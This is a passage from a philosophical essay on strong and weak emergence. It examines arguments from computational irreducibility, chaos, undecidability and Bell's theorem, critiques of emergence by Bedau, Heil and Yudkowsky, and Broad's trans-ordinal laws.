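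The resemblance is imperfect because defenders of strong emergence usually accept supervenience, which fails in Type 3. In Broad's account of chemistry, the arrangement of silver and chlorine atoms fixes every property of silver chloride, so each micro-state corresponds to one macro-state. The macro description could then pass the test, and Carroll and Parola would call the emergence weak.

They justify that label by saying that anyone who knew the micro theory, the micro-states and the coarse-graining could run the micro theory on a computer and infer the macro behaviour. For the glider, knowing the coarse-graining only requires knowing what "glider" means. But if experiences strongly emerge from brain states, the archangel could not work out the corresponding map from brain states to experiences. The test shows whether a macro description predicts reliably, but not whether anything explains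 why these micro-states go with those macro-states.

Type 2 also includes a case described by Carroll and Parola, in which a possible law makes electrons behave differently when atoms form something like a brain. They count this as weak emergence because the complete micro-state still determines what the electrons do, though they add that known physics gives no reason to expect such a law. Broad would have called the behaviour emergent in his sense, because nobody could discover the law by studying other wholes.

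### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no calculation can reach its outcome in fewer steps than the process itself takes. Bedau identifies this property with weak emergence. If even a perfect calculator could find no shortcut to a system's behaviour, one might conclude that the behaviour is in some way independent of the system's parts.

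Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility guarantees much less than this. Wolfram does not say exactly what counts as a step, so Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several ways to make the idea precise. One compares how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose a bacterium divides in two, its descendants do the same, and none dies. To find the number after 20 generations, a program could add one for each division, which takes 1,048,575 additions. This program is reducible because faster ones could double the total 20 times or calculate 2²⁰ with five multiplications.

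On this reading, a process is irreducible if no other method has a lower rate of growth. But a lower rate of growth guarantees a faster method only on very large problems. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives an example in which a method with a much higher rate of growth is faster until about the tenth generation. Irreducibility therefore does not rule out a faster way to predict the process over a limited time.

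Another reading uses problems for which every known exact method takes impractically long in the worst case. One example is finding the shortest route that visits each of a set of towns once and returns to the start. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a demon using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10⁶² centuries to solve this for 100 towns. That figure assumes a method as crude as trying every route. Programs that rule out most routes without trying them can solve many problems of this size exactly, and other programs quickly find routes that are nearly the shortest.

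Leaving out detail can also make prediction possible. In 2006, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that grouping neighbouring cells into blocks can turn an irreducible system of cells into one that follows a simple, predictable rule. Similarly, in one of Bedau's own examples, cells are born and survive only when exactly two neighbours are alive, and almost any starting pattern grows into a spreading, constantly changing mass. An observer can confidently predict that the mass will form but must run the game to know which cells will be alive.

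Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that weak emergence faces a dilemma. If it requires only that exact prediction be impossible without simulation, every natural process is emergent. If it concerns the less exact predictions that scientists actually make, irreducibility does not guarantee that prediction without simulation will fail. This is a serious problem for Bedau's attempt to distinguish weakly emergent behaviour objectively from other behaviour. It matters less for strong emergence, because even an irreducible process can be derived by working through its steps, although no shorter derivation exists.

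Some philosophers doubt that the result of a simulation counts as a prediction. Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, replies with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of a city. Households of two types start scattered at random and move if, say, more than 70% of their neighbours belong to the other type. Although each household tolerates a mixed neighbourhood, the city becomes segregated. If a real neighbourhood worked like this, a computer could show the pattern before it appeared, and researchers could see how the moves produced it. Lohse thinks it would be odd to call such behaviour strongly emergent when its origin is so clear.

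### Opaque and chaotic societies

Real societies are much harder to simulate than Schelling's model, and two arguments try to infer strong emergence from this difficulty. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that an organisation's response to an outside event depends on structures that its earlier decisions created. Two companies may react differently to the same tax reform because they have different histories, and outsiders cannot know those histories in enough detail to predict the reactions.

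Lohse answers that researchers can interview staff, read internal documents and reconstruct past decisions. This may be tedious and expensive, but he sees no barrier in principle. A defender of Luhmann could add that nobody can observe the thoughts of an organisation's members. Lohse replies that social scientists make rough predictions without such access, for example by inferring motives from behaviour and studying patterns common to many organisations.

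Luhmann's argument would not establish strong emergence even if the details of the internal structures were impossible to discover. It assumes that these structures produce the response and that we are ignorant of them, whereas strong emergence requires that the response not follow even from complete knowledge of the micro-state.

The other argument appeals to chaos. A system is chaotic if it follows fixed laws but tiny differences in its starting conditions grow exponentially. If an error in measuring such a system doubles every day, an error of one part in a billion becomes as large as the measured quantity in about 30 days. Making the measurement a thousand times more precise delays this by only ten days. The philosopher Achim Stephan has argued that societies can be unpredictable in this way. His example is the press conference in November 1989 at which an official's improvised answer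 led to the opening of the Berlin Wall.

Lohse accepts that chaos would put an insurmountable limit on human prediction, but he objects that nobody has shown that societies are chaotic. Showing this requires a mathematical model that fits the society and is sensitive enough to small differences in starting conditions. A story about a small cause with a large effect is not enough. It is often unclear even where one society ends and which quantities to measure. Economists still dispute whether stock markets are chaotic.

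This objection could fail, since future research might find a chaotic society. A more basic reason to reject chaos as grounds for strong emergence is that the laws of a chaotic system themselves turn the small difference into the large one, so the explanatory link is intact. A reasoner who knew the starting conditions exactly could follow it. Lohse says that this reply misses the point because people are not such reasoners. That is fair in a debate about what social scientists can predict, but strong emergence means that the link does not exist even for an unlimited reasoner.

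### Limits on computation in the universe

Such a reasoner may be physically impossible. Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes (2025), in *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem*, list reasons to think the universe can carry out only a finite number of computational steps. Nothing travels faster than light, a region of space can hold only so much information, matter can process information only so fast, and the universe may eventually run down.

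The physicist Paul Davies used limits of this kind to argue for emergence in 2004 and again in 2006. According to one estimate, the observable universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since it began. In quantum mechanics, a full description of 400 entangled particles with two possible states each can require 2⁴⁰⁰ numbers, which is also about 10¹²⁰. A full description of a larger system could require more numbers than the universe could calculate. Davies suggested that the laws of physics may be no more exact than the universe's computing capacity allows. If so, those laws would leave the behaviour of some complicated systems partly open, and higher-level laws could help determine it.

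Fritzman's argument about salt also relies on the limits of the universe. But a calculation that nobody can perform may still correctly describe what atoms do, because their behaviour does not depend on the calculation being performed. It would also be odd if salt were strongly emergent in our universe but not in a larger one with the same atoms and laws.

Davies's proposal goes further. If the laws governing the parts left the outcome open, even complete knowledge of the parts and their laws would not explain it, and a higher-level law that settled it would be something new. But this depends on the speculative idea that the laws of nature are only as precise as the universe's computing capacity allows. Physicists usually assume that the laws hold exactly, whether or not anything could work out their consequences. The proposal also implies that quantum mechanics should start to fail for sufficiently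 large entangled systems, which experiments could test.

### Undecidability

A mathematical limit on prediction would be harder to dismiss than a limit on hardware. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. This limit applies to the Game of Life because the grid can act as a general-purpose computer, with streams of gliders carrying signals and other patterns processing them. No procedure can therefore determine the long-run fate of every starting pattern.

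The R-pentomino's fate was settled after 1,103 steps, and a single glider's after four. As Tabatabaei Ghomi points out, Turing's result rules out any single method that works in every case, but it allows many methods that each work for a large class of cases. The lack of a general algorithm therefore does not imply that a given case has no explanation.

That does not mean that every case has a proof. For any consistent list of axioms that a program could write out and that is strong enough for arithmetic, there is a program that runs for ever although the axioms cannot prove that it does. The fact that it runs for ever seems to follow from its micro-state without being derivable from it. But for each step, a finite derivation shows that the program is still running at that step, so every event in the program's run can be explained. The axioms lack a single finite argument that covers all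 the steps at once.

Physicists have found undecidable questions in idealised models of matter too. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets, each of which points up or down and affects its neighbours. In 2009, Mile Gu and colleagues proved that many large-scale properties of infinite, repeating Ising lattices cannot in general be derived from a microscopic description. To prove this, they constructed lattices whose lowest-energy arrangement encodes the behaviour of a computer. *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* (Schmickl, 2022) cites the result as a demonstration that some macroscopic features cannot be explained by a purely microscopic model.

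This overstates what the proof establishes. The proof concerns a whole class of lattices and, like Turing's, leaves open the possibility that each lattice people care about has its own derivation. It also requires the lattice to be infinite. A real magnet contains a finite number of atoms, and a finite version of the model has a finite number of possible arrangements of the tiny magnets. The archangel could check the energy of each arrangement and find the lowest. This would take an extremely long time, but a property is not strongly emergent just because it takes a long time to derive.

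Murialdo and colleagues argue for strong emergence from the halting problem. They rely on the theorem MIP* = RE, which Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved. RE is the class of problems for which a program can confirm every "yes" answer if it runs for long enough, although it may run for ever when the answer is "no". The halting problem belongs to this class, since running a program until it stops confirms that it does. MIP* is the class of problems for which a checker with modest resources can verify a "yes" by questioning several much more powerful "provers" that share entangled particles but cannot communicate. The theorem says that the two classes are the same.

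A checker can therefore become convinced that a program stops without running it. Murialdo and colleagues illustrate this with two marbles that feel identical but differ in colour. Alice, who is blind, doubts that they differ. She hides the marbles behind her back, swaps them or not, and asks Bob which is which. If Bob were guessing, his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. If he is right every time, Alice can be convinced that the marbles differ even though she cannot see them.

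The argument then assumes a universe that is, or runs on, a computer with finite capacity. Some programs stop only after more steps than this universe could ever perform. Nothing inside the universe could find out that such a program stops by running it, but a robot could question some provers, become convinced that it stops, and raise its arm as a result. Murialdo and colleagues conclude that a fact nobody could derive from the bottom up would then have helped to cause a physical event. They give six conditions that would together be sufficient for strong emergence and argue that five hold. The sixth, which they defend only as plausible, is that the answer and the evidence for it can be found inside the universe without outside help.

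The argument has another weakness besides the sixth condition. The provers can convince a checker only when the program does stop, and the run of any program that stops is itself a finite derivation of that fact. The halting problem is undecidable because of programs that never stop, so its undecidability does not support the argument. Like Fritzman's, the argument depends on the universe's limited capacity. Murialdo and colleagues grant that the truth about the program is probably "logically entailed from the bottom up".

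The robot's movement can also be fully explained. The robot receives messages, carries out a short check and raises its arm if the check succeeds. Anyone who knew its circuits, the messages and the random numbers it used could follow each step. That the program stops helps explain why provers could send convincing messages, but it has no additional effect on the arm beyond what happens through these steps.

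### Whether a simulation could show strong emergence

Schmickl argues that strong emergence can arise even in the Game of Life. He ran the game on a grid of 201 by 201 cells with opposite edges joined, starting from random patterns with between 0% and 100% of the cells alive. He ran each percentage 30 times, for 5,000 steps each time. The great majority of runs that started with between about 7% and 70% of the cells alive ended with about 2.9% alive.

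He then tried to predict this figure from the rules without running the game. Three living neighbours can produce a birth, while four or more cause death, so he reasoned that the population should balance at about 3.5 living neighbours out of eight, or 43.75%. This is roughly 15 times too high. The same kind of reasoning worked much better for three games with slightly different rules. The predictions were 56%, 31% and 56%, and the simulations gave 51%, 27% and 48%.

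A more detailed model, which divided the grid into empty, frozen and active regions, needed seven numbers that Schmickl could not derive from the rules. He suggests that the final density is strongly emergent, but says he has no definitive proof. On his account, the cells form patterns, which is weak emergence, and the patterns then change the conditions under which the cells act. He argues that this feedback makes it impossible to calculate the density from the rules.

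It is possible to see why his first prediction failed. Suppose that a fraction p of the cells are alive and scattered at random. A cell's chance of having exactly two living neighbours is then 28p²(1−p)⁶, and its chance of having exactly three is 56p³(1−p)⁵. Adding the living cells that survive to the dead cells that come alive gives the fraction alive after one step:

28p³(1−p)⁵(3−p)

This equals p when p is about 0.37, so even a more careful average predicts a population of 37%. The error comes from assuming that the cells stay scattered at random. In the real game they soon form blocks, blinking lines and other lasting patterns with empty space around them. The formula implies that if the final 2.9% were scattered at random, most of those cells would die at once. The density depends on how the living cells are arranged, which is part of the micro-state but is left out of the average.

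Schmickl shows that two simplified models fail, but this does not show that there is no link between the cells and the density. His test for weak emergence excludes simulation, whereas Bedau's definition allows it. The grid has 40,401 cells, so the number of possible starting patterns is finite (2⁴⁰⁴⁰¹). The archangel could run them all and work out the density that results from each. Schmickl's 3,030 runs are a small sample of that derivation. The feedback does not change this, because each cell still responds only to its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Saying that a cell lies in a frozen region summarises what the cells around it are doing.

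Schmickl also proposes presuming that emergence is strong until someone produces a model that predicts the whole from the parts. That would turn every gap in current knowledge into a presumed case of strong emergence.

The same reasoning applies to any program, whether it is a model of traffic, a grid of cells or a language model. Running the program derives its later states from its rules and starting state. Any property we can define in terms of those states also follows, so it cannot be strongly emergent relative to the program.

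A programmer could still build a world in which Broad's idea holds for an observer inside it. The programmer could add a rule to the Game of Life that makes a certain cell come alive whenever a particular pattern fills the 10,000 cells around it. An observer who studied only smaller patterns would learn Conway's two rules and have no reason to suspect a third. By Broad's test, the behaviour of the large pattern would be emergent, since nobody could deduce it from how cells behave in other patterns. The programmer could deduce it easily, but only because the program already contains the extra rule.

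Running a simulation also lets us derive only what we can define in terms of the program's states. Even if the computer had experiences, we could learn from the run how every simulated part behaved, but not whether or why those states came with experiences.

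## The argument that strong emergence cannot feature in scientific explanation

Running a simulation for longer, or on a bigger computer, would not produce an explanatory link that does not exist. Critics of strong emergence build a general argument on this absence:

1. To explain a macro-state scientifically is to give an explanatory link from the micro-state to the macro-state.
2. A macro-state is strongly emergent only if there is no such link, even in principle.
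3. Therefore, strong emergence cannot feature in a scientific explanation.

Step 2 follows from the definition. Step 1 is a claim about science that philosophers dispute. Some think an unexplained law could connect the parts with the whole well enough, and others point out that many good explanations leave out the parts.

Even if step 1 is true, step 3 does not follow. The premises imply only that no scientific explanation tells us why a system has a strongly emergent macro-state. But a fact can feature in an explanation even if nothing explains that fact. Newton used gravity to explain the tides, although he could not say why masses attract each other. Similarly, if thirst strongly emerged from brain states, a physiologist could still cite it to explain why someone drank. To reach step 3, critics would have to add that scientists may cite only what they can explain. Since explanations have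 to stop somewhere, that rule would leave scientists with nothing to cite.

Bedau writes that "strong emergence starts where scientific explanation ends", which sounds like step 3. But he also allows that strongly emergent powers, if there were any, could play a "primitive role" in science, as starting points that nothing explains. His main complaint is that almost every attempt to find scientific evidence for strong emergence relies on one "moribund" example, the neuroscientist Roger Sperry's account of consciousness from the 1960s. This complaint is about strong emergence itself, but it rests on what science has found so far and doesn't show that science could never use strong emergence.

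People draw at least four conclusions from the argument:

- Calling a property strongly emergent does not explain it.
- Nobody can explain a strongly emergent property from the parts.
- Science could never have grounds for calling anything strongly emergent.
- Nothing is strongly emergent.

The definition of strong emergence is enough to show that calling a property strongly emergent does not explain it. With some care, the definition can also be used to show that the parts do not explain the property. But it does not settle what evidence scientists could have or give any reason to think that strong emergence never occurs.

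### A label is not an explanation

Saying that experience "strongly emerges" does not explain why brains produce it. At most, someone who hears this learns that the parts of the brain don't explain it, which may be worth knowing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, complained more broadly in 2007 about the word "emergence". He proposed deleting "emergent" from a sentence and checking whether anything was lost. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing", and he thought both sentences fit exactly the same observations. He added that one could replace "emergent" with "magical" and know just as much about intelligence. He did not object to saying that something emerges from its parts if the speaker then gives a specific model of how it does so.

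*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that calling something emergent does make a prediction. If consciousness is an emergent property of the brain, no single neuron is conscious to any degree, and finding a conscious neuron would refute the claim. The post compares "emergent" with "recursive", which describes a program that solves a problem by applying itself to smaller versions of it. Knowing that a sorting program is recursive is not enough to write it, but it reduces the number of approaches to consider.

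A commenter objected that this meaning is too broad to be useful. No neuron weighs a kilogram, so weighing more than a kilogram would be an emergent property of the brain, just as appreciating Mozart would. Another commenter quoted Yudkowsky's complaint, in reply to an earlier critic, that people who defend the word give it "a different meaning every time".

The dispute resumed in 2025 with another LessWrong post, *Emergence Spirals—what Yudkowsky gets wrong*, which called the comparison with magic a straw man. One commenter looked for people who really talk that way and found an interview in which Steven Johnson, who wrote a popular book on emergence, called it "something magical that happens in certain systems". The poster replied that Johnson was speaking loosely, since his example was an ant colony and nobody thinks ants are supernatural.

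Most of Yudkowsky's argument concerns loose use of the word "emergence", and much of the rest concerns properties that the parts do explain. One commenter in 2025 distinguished the two kinds of emergence and thought that Yudkowsky's real target was the strong kind. But deleting "strongly emergent" from "Intelligence is a strongly emergent product of neurons firing" removes the implication that nobody will ever derive intelligence from neurons, which a single successful derivation would refute. Yudkowsky's deletion test therefore does not show that claims of strong emergence are empty, although he is right that they do not explain anything.

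In *What is emergence, after all?*, the network scientist Abbas Rizi makes a similar complaint about scientific papers. He retells a Persian story about an art teacher who could not draw a horse's hooves, so he hid them in tall grass and told his students that horses belong in fields. Rizi thinks many authors use the word "emergence" in the same way, to hide the point where their models stop working. This too is an objection to loose use of the word, and Rizi defends weak emergence.

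### Explaining the property from the parts

If strong emergence is the absence of an explanatory link, then by definition nobody can explain a strongly emergent property from the parts. Chalmers instead defines strong emergence by the failure of deduction, so the same conclusion requires the further premise that an explanation from the parts would have to be a deduction. Wilson defines it by the whole having a new power, and the conclusion may not follow from this, because someone could still derive the new power from a general law.

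Whether a strongly emergent property can be explained also depends on what the explanation may include besides the parts. In *The Material Mind*, Max Kistler uses Broad's phrase "laws of composition" for laws that fix the properties of a whole, given the properties of its parts and how they interact. Anyone who knows the right law can explain why the whole has the property, but the law itself may have no explanation. Kistler thinks the sense of mystery around mental properties belongs at least partly to such laws. Vintiadis (2018), in *There is Nothing (Really) Wrong with Emergent Brute Facts*, agrees that once an explanation includes the laws, the laws are brute, or unexplained, and the emergent property no longer is. We can therefore safely conclude that the parts *alone* do not explain a strongly emergent property, but not that nothing does.

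Rizi also writes that any scientific explanation must refer to a system's constituents and their interactions. He argues that invoking strong emergence to explain consciousness or social behaviour introduces causal principles that are not grounded in how the parts behave, which "steps outside the scope of scientific method". Unlike his story about the horse, this is an objection to strong emergence itself.

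But the requirement to refer to constituents is step 1 of the argument again, and Rizi doesn't defend it. Physics has gained new basic principles before. In the nineteenth century, many physicists tried to derive electricity and magnetism from the mechanics of an invisible medium, the ether. They eventually gave up and accepted charge and the electromagnetic field as basic. Nobody thinks they left science by doing so, because the new principles came with testable equations. A law linking parts with wholes would be stranger, since it would apply only to complicated systems, whereas even two electrons obey the laws of electromagnetism. Still, a precise law of this kind would make predictions. Rizi's charge is fair against the movements he mentions that made strong-sounding claims and offered nothing to test.

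### Whether a failed search is evidence

The statistician Cosma Shalizi doubts that anyone could establish a case of strong emergence. In his online notebook on emergent properties, he considers properties that nobody could deduce from the parts, even with complete knowledge of their relations. He accepts that one such property would refute universal reductionism, but he thinks our failure to deduce a property could only ever justify saying that it *may* be emergent.

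Symons (2018), in *Brute Facts about Emergence*, makes the same distinction between lacking an explanation and knowing that there is none. When people hear that an aeroplane's disappearance is unexplained, they assume that nobody has explained it yet. It would be extraordinary to say that it disappeared for no reason.

The magazine introduction to the philosopher John Heil's *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science* (October 2025) makes a similar charge, accusing scientists and philosophers of "mistaking gaps in explanation for gaps in reality". The wording may be the magazine's rather than Heil's, and his own list of publications gives the article a milder title, "Emergence: Fact or Fantasy?". In the article, Heil objects to loose use of the term, complaining that people who disagree about causation at least share clear examples of it, whereas rival accounts of emergence seem to describe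 entirely different things. But his earlier *The Last Word on Emergence* (Heil 2023) attacks the metaphysical doctrine, taking Wilson's account as its main example.

The charge about gaps is correct against anyone who argues that a property must be strongly emergent because nobody has explained it. But to conclude that science could *never* have grounds for strong emergence, a critic must also assume that only a failed search for an explanation could be evidence that none exists, and that a failed search never counts as evidence.

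A failed search can count. Astronomers once looked for a planet, Vulcan, inside the orbit of Mercury. They never proved that it was not there, but they had good grounds for thinking so, because their telescopes would probably have shown it. The same reasoning applies to explanations. Let *s* be the probability that a search would have succeeded if there had been an explanation to find. When the search fails, the odds that there is no explanation are multiplied by

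1 / (1 − *s*)

Suppose we initially give strong emergence a probability of 1%. A failed search then raises this to about 9% if *s* is 0.9, but only to about 1.1% if *s* is 0.1.

Nobody knows how to estimate *s*, because an explanation may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet, whereas astronomers knew what a planet would look like and where to point their telescopes. Broad published his defence of emergence in 1925, and Erwin Schrödinger published the basic equation of quantum mechanics a year later. Before then, chemists could have spent decades trying to derive the behaviour of compounds with almost no chance of success, so their failure would have been only weak evidence that no derivation existed.

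Vintiadis also describes the possibility that an explanation exists but human minds cannot grasp it. In that case *s* is zero however long people search, and they would learn nothing from their failure.

Vintiadis nevertheless thinks that existing evidence favours some brute emergent facts, with consciousness as her main example. Critics often argue that science has explained many things that once seemed inexplicable, so it will probably explain the rest. She replies that these successes do not entitle anyone to assume that science will explain consciousness. She argues that at some point it becomes inappropriate to insist that there must be an explanation, when the best investigations have found none and nobody has any idea what one would be like.

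She is right that past successes guarantee nothing, but they make it reasonable to start with a low probability of strong emergence. Having no idea what an explanation would be like is weak evidence that there is none, because chemists in 1900 could have said the same about chemical bonds. Failed searches can therefore support strong emergence, but so far they support it only slightly.

### Bell's theorem

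Better evidence would be a proof that no explanation is possible. Symons points out that physics has a proof of roughly this kind. In 1964, John Bell showed that a class of explanations, including ones nobody had thought of, could not account for certain predictions of quantum mechanics.

A simple version uses pairs of photons, or particles of light, that fly apart from a common source. Each photon meets a filter and either passes through or is blocked. Experimenters can set each filter to one of three angles, 60 degrees apart. For suitably prepared photons, quantum mechanics predicts that when both filters are at the same angle, either both photons pass or both are blocked.

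The obvious explanation is that the photons leave the source with matching properties that settle in advance what each will do. Physicists call such properties *hidden variables*. Suppose that the angle of one filter cannot affect what happens at the other, and that the photons' properties do not depend on which angles the experimenters will choose. Then each pair must leave the source with an outcome already fixed for all three angles. Writing P for "pass" and B for "blocked", there are eight possibilities:

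PPP, PPB, PBP, BPP, PBB, BPB, BBP, BBB

When the filters are at different angles, the two photons still always do the same thing with PPP or BBB. Each of the other six has two letters alike and one different. With PPB, for example, the photons match if the filters are at the first and second angles, but not if one of them is at the third. So for each of these six, exactly one of the three possible pairs of angles gives a match. If experimenters choose among the pairs at random, the photons must match at least one third of the time, whatever mixture of the eight the source produces.

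Quantum mechanics predicts that they match only one quarter of the time, since the probability is the square of the cosine of 60 degrees. Experimenters have tested predictions like this many times, and according to Encyclopedia.pub, every test so far has been inconsistent with local hidden variables, which allow no influence between the two sides.

LibreTexts' *Bell's Theorem* stresses that the proof requires no details of the hidden-variable theory, only that it is deterministic and local. The proof can therefore exclude theories that nobody has written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* states more carefully that the result also depends on certain auxiliary conditions, including the assumption that the photons' properties do not depend on the experimenters' choices.

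Bell's theorem rules out only local explanations of the matches. It does not rule out the nonlocal theory David Bohm published in 1952, in which hidden variables explain the quantum predictions but the setting of one filter can instantly affect a distant particle. Strong emergence would require that the matches have no explanation at all.

### What a comparable proof would need

Symons notes that results like Bell's are rare and occur only where the definitions are formal and extremely precise. A proof of strong emergence would need precise definitions of the micro-state, the macro-state and an explanatory link. The last definition would have to cover every kind of explanation that might connect the two states, not just deductions or mechanisms.

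It would also need something to replace the experiments that tested Bell's result. Those tests were possible because local theories predict a match at least a third of the time, while quantum mechanics predicts a match a quarter of the time. Strong emergence may not lead to different predictions. If silver and chlorine always form a compound with the same properties, chemists will observe those properties whether or not anything explains them. An experiment could help only if the parts inside certain wholes moved differently from how the laws found in simpler systems predict. Even then, someone might find a more general law that covered both cases.

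The other method is purely logical. One can prove that a statement does not follow from others by describing a possible case in which the others are true and the statement is false. Mathematicians used this method to show that Euclid's parallel postulate does not follow from his other axioms, by describing geometries in which those axioms hold and the postulate fails.

Broad's two taps can be used to construct a small proof of the same form. Two taps that share a narrow pipe can deliver a different total from two taps on separate pipes, even if each tap delivers the same amount when it runs alone. The total therefore does not follow from what each tap delivers alone. The proof is valid, but nobody would call the total strongly emergent, because the premises left out the pipes. Proving strong emergence would require certainty that the premises left out nothing relevant about the parts, and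 no one has a complete list of the facts and laws of nature.

Bell did not need a complete list because he found a feature that a whole class of theories shares. The philosopher Gerald Vision tried something similar for consciousness in 2011. According to Vintiadis, he argued that neuroscience by its nature describes what brain states do and which mental states accompany them, so it cannot explain why consciousness accompanies brain states. She objects that such an argument shows at most the limits of one explanatory tool, which we should not confuse with the limits of the world. Excluding one class of explanations establishes strong emergence only if there are no others, and Bohm's theory exposes the same gap in physics.

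Symons thinks that weak emergence already provides a respectable kind of brute fact. Suppose there is no shortcut for working out a later pattern in a cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life, from the starting pattern. In his view, the later pattern then has no explanation beyond the sequence of steps that produced it. But those steps are themselves an explanation, as they were for the R-pentomino, so a proof that there is no shortcut would rule out only shorter explanations.

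### Whether anything is strongly emergent

Even if science could neither explain strongly emergent properties nor ever have grounds for believing in them, they could still exist, just as there could be stars too distant for their light ever to reach us. To conclude that nothing is strongly emergent, a critic must add a premise about the world.

One candidate is the *principle of sufficient reason*, which states that everything that is the case has an explanation. If this is true, nothing is brute and strong emergence is impossible. But the principle has an awkward consequence, which Symons attributes to the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. The argument runs roughly as follows:

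1. Combine every truth that could have been false into one enormous truth.
2. By the principle, something explains this enormous truth.
3. If the explanation could have been false, it is already part of the enormous truth, so it would have to help explain itself.
4. If the explanation could not have been false, and it guarantees what it explains, then the enormous truth could not have been false either.

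Step 4 contradicts step 1, so the principle implies that nothing could have been otherwise. One can avoid this by denying that an explanation has to guarantee what it explains, but Symons says that most metaphysicians reject the strong forms of the principle. He suggests keeping it as a working rule that researchers should be sceptical of claims that a fact has no explanation, because looking for explanations has usually succeeded. The philosopher Arthur Pap went further in 1952, accusing believers in absolute unpredictability of "metaphysical obscurantism". This is reasonable as a warning against giving up too early, but a good research policy does not show that every search will succeed.

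Most critics accept that some facts of fundamental physics are brute and deny only that there are brute facts about wholes. Galen Strawson argued in 2006 that emergence cannot be brute, because an emergent property must appear in virtue of something about the parts. Vintiadis answers that a law could connect the parts to the emergent property without any further reason, just as physicists accept that masses attract without one. Even if Strawson is right, it does not follow that physics explains everything. Strawson himself used the argument to support panpsychism, the view that the basic parts of the world already have some form of experience.

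Shalizi offers a different reason to doubt that there is room for strong emergence. If a macro-state supervenes on the micro-state, each micro-state goes with exactly one macro-state. The macro-state is therefore a function of the micro-state, and Shalizi says that this is all reductionists ask for. He is right about the mathematics, but a function need not follow any rule that explains it. A telephone directory, for example, is a function from subscribers to numbers, but it does not explain why anyone has the number they do. Defenders of strong emergence can accept that the function from micro-states to macro-states exists and say that, like the directory, it does not explain why each micro-state goes with the macro-state it does.

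Mind Matters' *Is “emergence” — materialism’s bandaid — bad science?* quotes Heil's description of critics who hold that every feature of a complex whole is resultant. On their view, a tomato has powers that none of its parts has, but these are nothing over and above the parts and their organisation. This may well be true of tomatoes, but applied to everything it is the claim that nothing is strongly emergent, so it cannot be the reason for believing that claim.

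Simplicity is a more modest reason to doubt strong emergence, since it is sensible to prefer the theory with fewer brute facts when two theories explain the same facts. Vintiadis replies that this helps only when there are two successful theories to compare, and nobody has a theory that explains consciousness from physics. Simplicity can be a reason to try one kind of theory first, but it cannot show that the theory will succeed. Even Bedau, a critic of strong emergence, writes that it is not a necessary truth that the powers of the parts determine those of the whole, and that people should accept strong emergence if the evidence is compelling enough.

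## Whether unexplained laws can link parts to wholes

The critics' first premise is that a scientific explanation of a macro-state must provide an explanatory link from the micro-state. A reply can be built from what Broad wrote in 1925. Suppose experiments establish a law that wholes with a certain arrangement of parts always have a certain property, and nothing explains this law. Scientists could still use it to explain why a particular whole has the property, much as they use gravity to explain why a stone falls.

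### Trans-ordinal laws

Broad pictured nature as a series of layers, which he called orders. Things in each order are made of things from the order below, as living bodies are made of chemical compounds and compounds are made of elements. An *intra-ordinal* law connects properties within one order, such as reproduction and the other distinctive properties of living bodies. A *trans-ordinal* law connects neighbouring orders. It states that anything made of certain lower-order things, in certain proportions and a certain arrangement, has a property that none of those things has and that nobody could deduce from the laws of composition found in lower orders.

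Only some properties of a living body would need an unexplained law to link them to its parts. Broad suggested reproduction as a candidate, but he thought many facts about the heartbeat might follow from the structure of the body and the chemistry and mechanics of non-living matter. Mass needs no special law, since living and non-living things both have it.

Researchers can discover a trans-ordinal law through ordinary laboratory work. They vary one constituent while keeping the other constituents and the structure fixed, or they vary only the structure. For example, a chemist can replace the chlorine in silver chloride with bromine or iodine. The chloride is white, the bromide cream and the iodide yellow, and after seeing a few samples of each, the chemist can predict the colour of the next. Some of these laws cover many substances, such as the one organic chemists knew that a particular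 grouping of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen atoms makes a compound acidic.

Broad wrote that a trans-ordinal law "is as good a law as any other", because researchers can use it to design experiments, make predictions and control things. It is peculiar only in that nobody can discover it before observing an example of the higher-order thing.

### Natural piety

Emergentists recommended an attitude towards such laws called "natural piety", a term that comes from the Australian-born philosopher Samuel Alexander. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Alexander*, he arranged the world in levels, with space and time at the bottom. In *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920), he wrote that the existence of emergent qualities "admits no explanation" and that investigators should accept it with natural piety.

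Symons traces the phrase to Wordsworth's poem "My Heart Leaps Up", in which the poet sees a rainbow and hopes he will always feel as he does then. The rainbow moves him whether or not he knows any optics. On this reading, Alexander thought that investigators similarly have to accept emergent qualities, even if, like him, they would much prefer an explanation. He confessed to a horror of ideas that the mind treats as ultimate. It is uncertain how strong a form of emergence he accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he also called his view "a species of the identity doctrine", which may bring it closer to weak emergence.

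Broad mocked natural piety as the "philosophic jam" that helps people swallow a fact whole, but he was criticising a cruder view, on which oxygen and hydrogen behave differently without any difference in their parts or structure. A trans-ordinal law leaves less to accept without explanation, because it identifies the parts and the arrangement on which the property depends. Natural piety also does not have to mean giving up on analysis. The emergentist Lloyd Morgan, whom Vintiadis quotes, wrote that accepting emergence "imperatively demands" a resolute attempt to analyse it further.

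### Explaining with an unexplained law

A trans-ordinal law permits an explanation of this form:

1. Whenever parts of kinds A and B stand in relation R, the whole they form has property P.
2. In this whole, parts of kinds A and B stand in relation R.
3. Therefore, this whole has P.

For silver chloride, A and B are silver and chlorine, R is the way they combine in the solid, and P might be its white colour.

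This counts as an explanation on Hempel and Oppenheim's account. The conclusion follows logically from premises that experiments can test, and it would not follow without the law in the first line. Kistler agrees in *The Material Mind* that this is an explanation in a minimal sense. But the account may count too many deductions as explanations. Broad held that only silver chloride has all of its characteristic properties, so a chemist who finds those properties in an unknown powder can deduce that it contains silver and chlorine. This deduction also uses a law, but the powder's properties do not explain why it contains silver. The same difficulty arises with the flagpole and its shadow, and it applies equally to deductions from the laws of physics.

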